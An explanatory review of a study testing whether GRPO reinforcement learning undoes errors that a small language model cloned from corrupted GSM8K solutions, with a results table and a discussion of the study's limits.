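Developers now commonly use cloning before reinforcement learning. According to Jiang and colleagues, published applications increasingly combined the two between 2023 and 2025. Models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, as one of DeepSeek's did, do not reliably produce readable reasoning traces. DeepSeek therefore also used a "cold start", in which the model clones selected traces before reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek filtered out traces with wrong answers.

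Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested whether such filtering is necessary. They took about 6,900 correct solutions to GSM8K's school mathematics problems and introduced realistic errors, such as a wrong operation or a missing step, then carried each error through to the final answer. In some versions, they corrupted only the working or only the answer. They made 360 corrupted datasets, with errors in 10% to 100% of the solutions. They trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model to imitate each dataset, then applied GRPO using the original problems and correct answers.

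They also tried behaviour cloning on as few as eight three-line examples of simple addition, which showed only the format of a solution. One set of examples had correct sums and the other had wrong ones. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two sampled answers was correct.

| Data for cloning | After cloning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.0% |
| Correct solutions | 43.6% | 60.7% |
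| All solutions corrupted, average | 13.8% | about 60% |
| Eight correct sums | | 60.9% |
| Eight incorrect sums | | 69.3% |

Misra and colleagues conclude that a model learns mainly form from cloning and finds the reasoning through reinforcement learning. This resembles the superficial alignment hypothesis, applied only to the cloning stage. Form also seems to partly explain why the model scored only 35% without cloning. The evaluation accepted only answers in an exact format, and when the model had 32 attempts at each problem instead of two, its score rose to 80.1%, within ten points of the cloned models.

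Training on eight trivial incorrect sums led to a final score more than eight points higher than training on eight correct ones. This surprising result should be treated with caution, because such a large gap suggests that small details of the examples or the training run matter a great deal. Most of the other small sets of sums, correct or incorrect, also led to better final scores than the full solutions did. Misra and colleagues suggest that long training on detailed solutions limits what the model later explores. But the small sets differed from the full dataset in both the amount and the detail of the training, so the experiment does not show which caused the difference in scores.

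The reported scores after cloning also have almost no correlation with those after GRPO. This adds little, because the worst corrupted dataset finished only 1.8 points below the correct one, leaving hardly any variation to explain. Still, a developer could not have used the cloning score to predict the GRPO score in this setting.

The results come from one small model and one set of problems with known answers. GRPO could undo the cloned errors because they led to wrong final answers, which received no reward. Reinforcement learning does not directly discourage cloned habits that have no effect on the reward. A made-up detail that raters fail to notice could remain after the second stage, so careful filtering of demonstrations may matter more for an assistant than it did for school mathematics.
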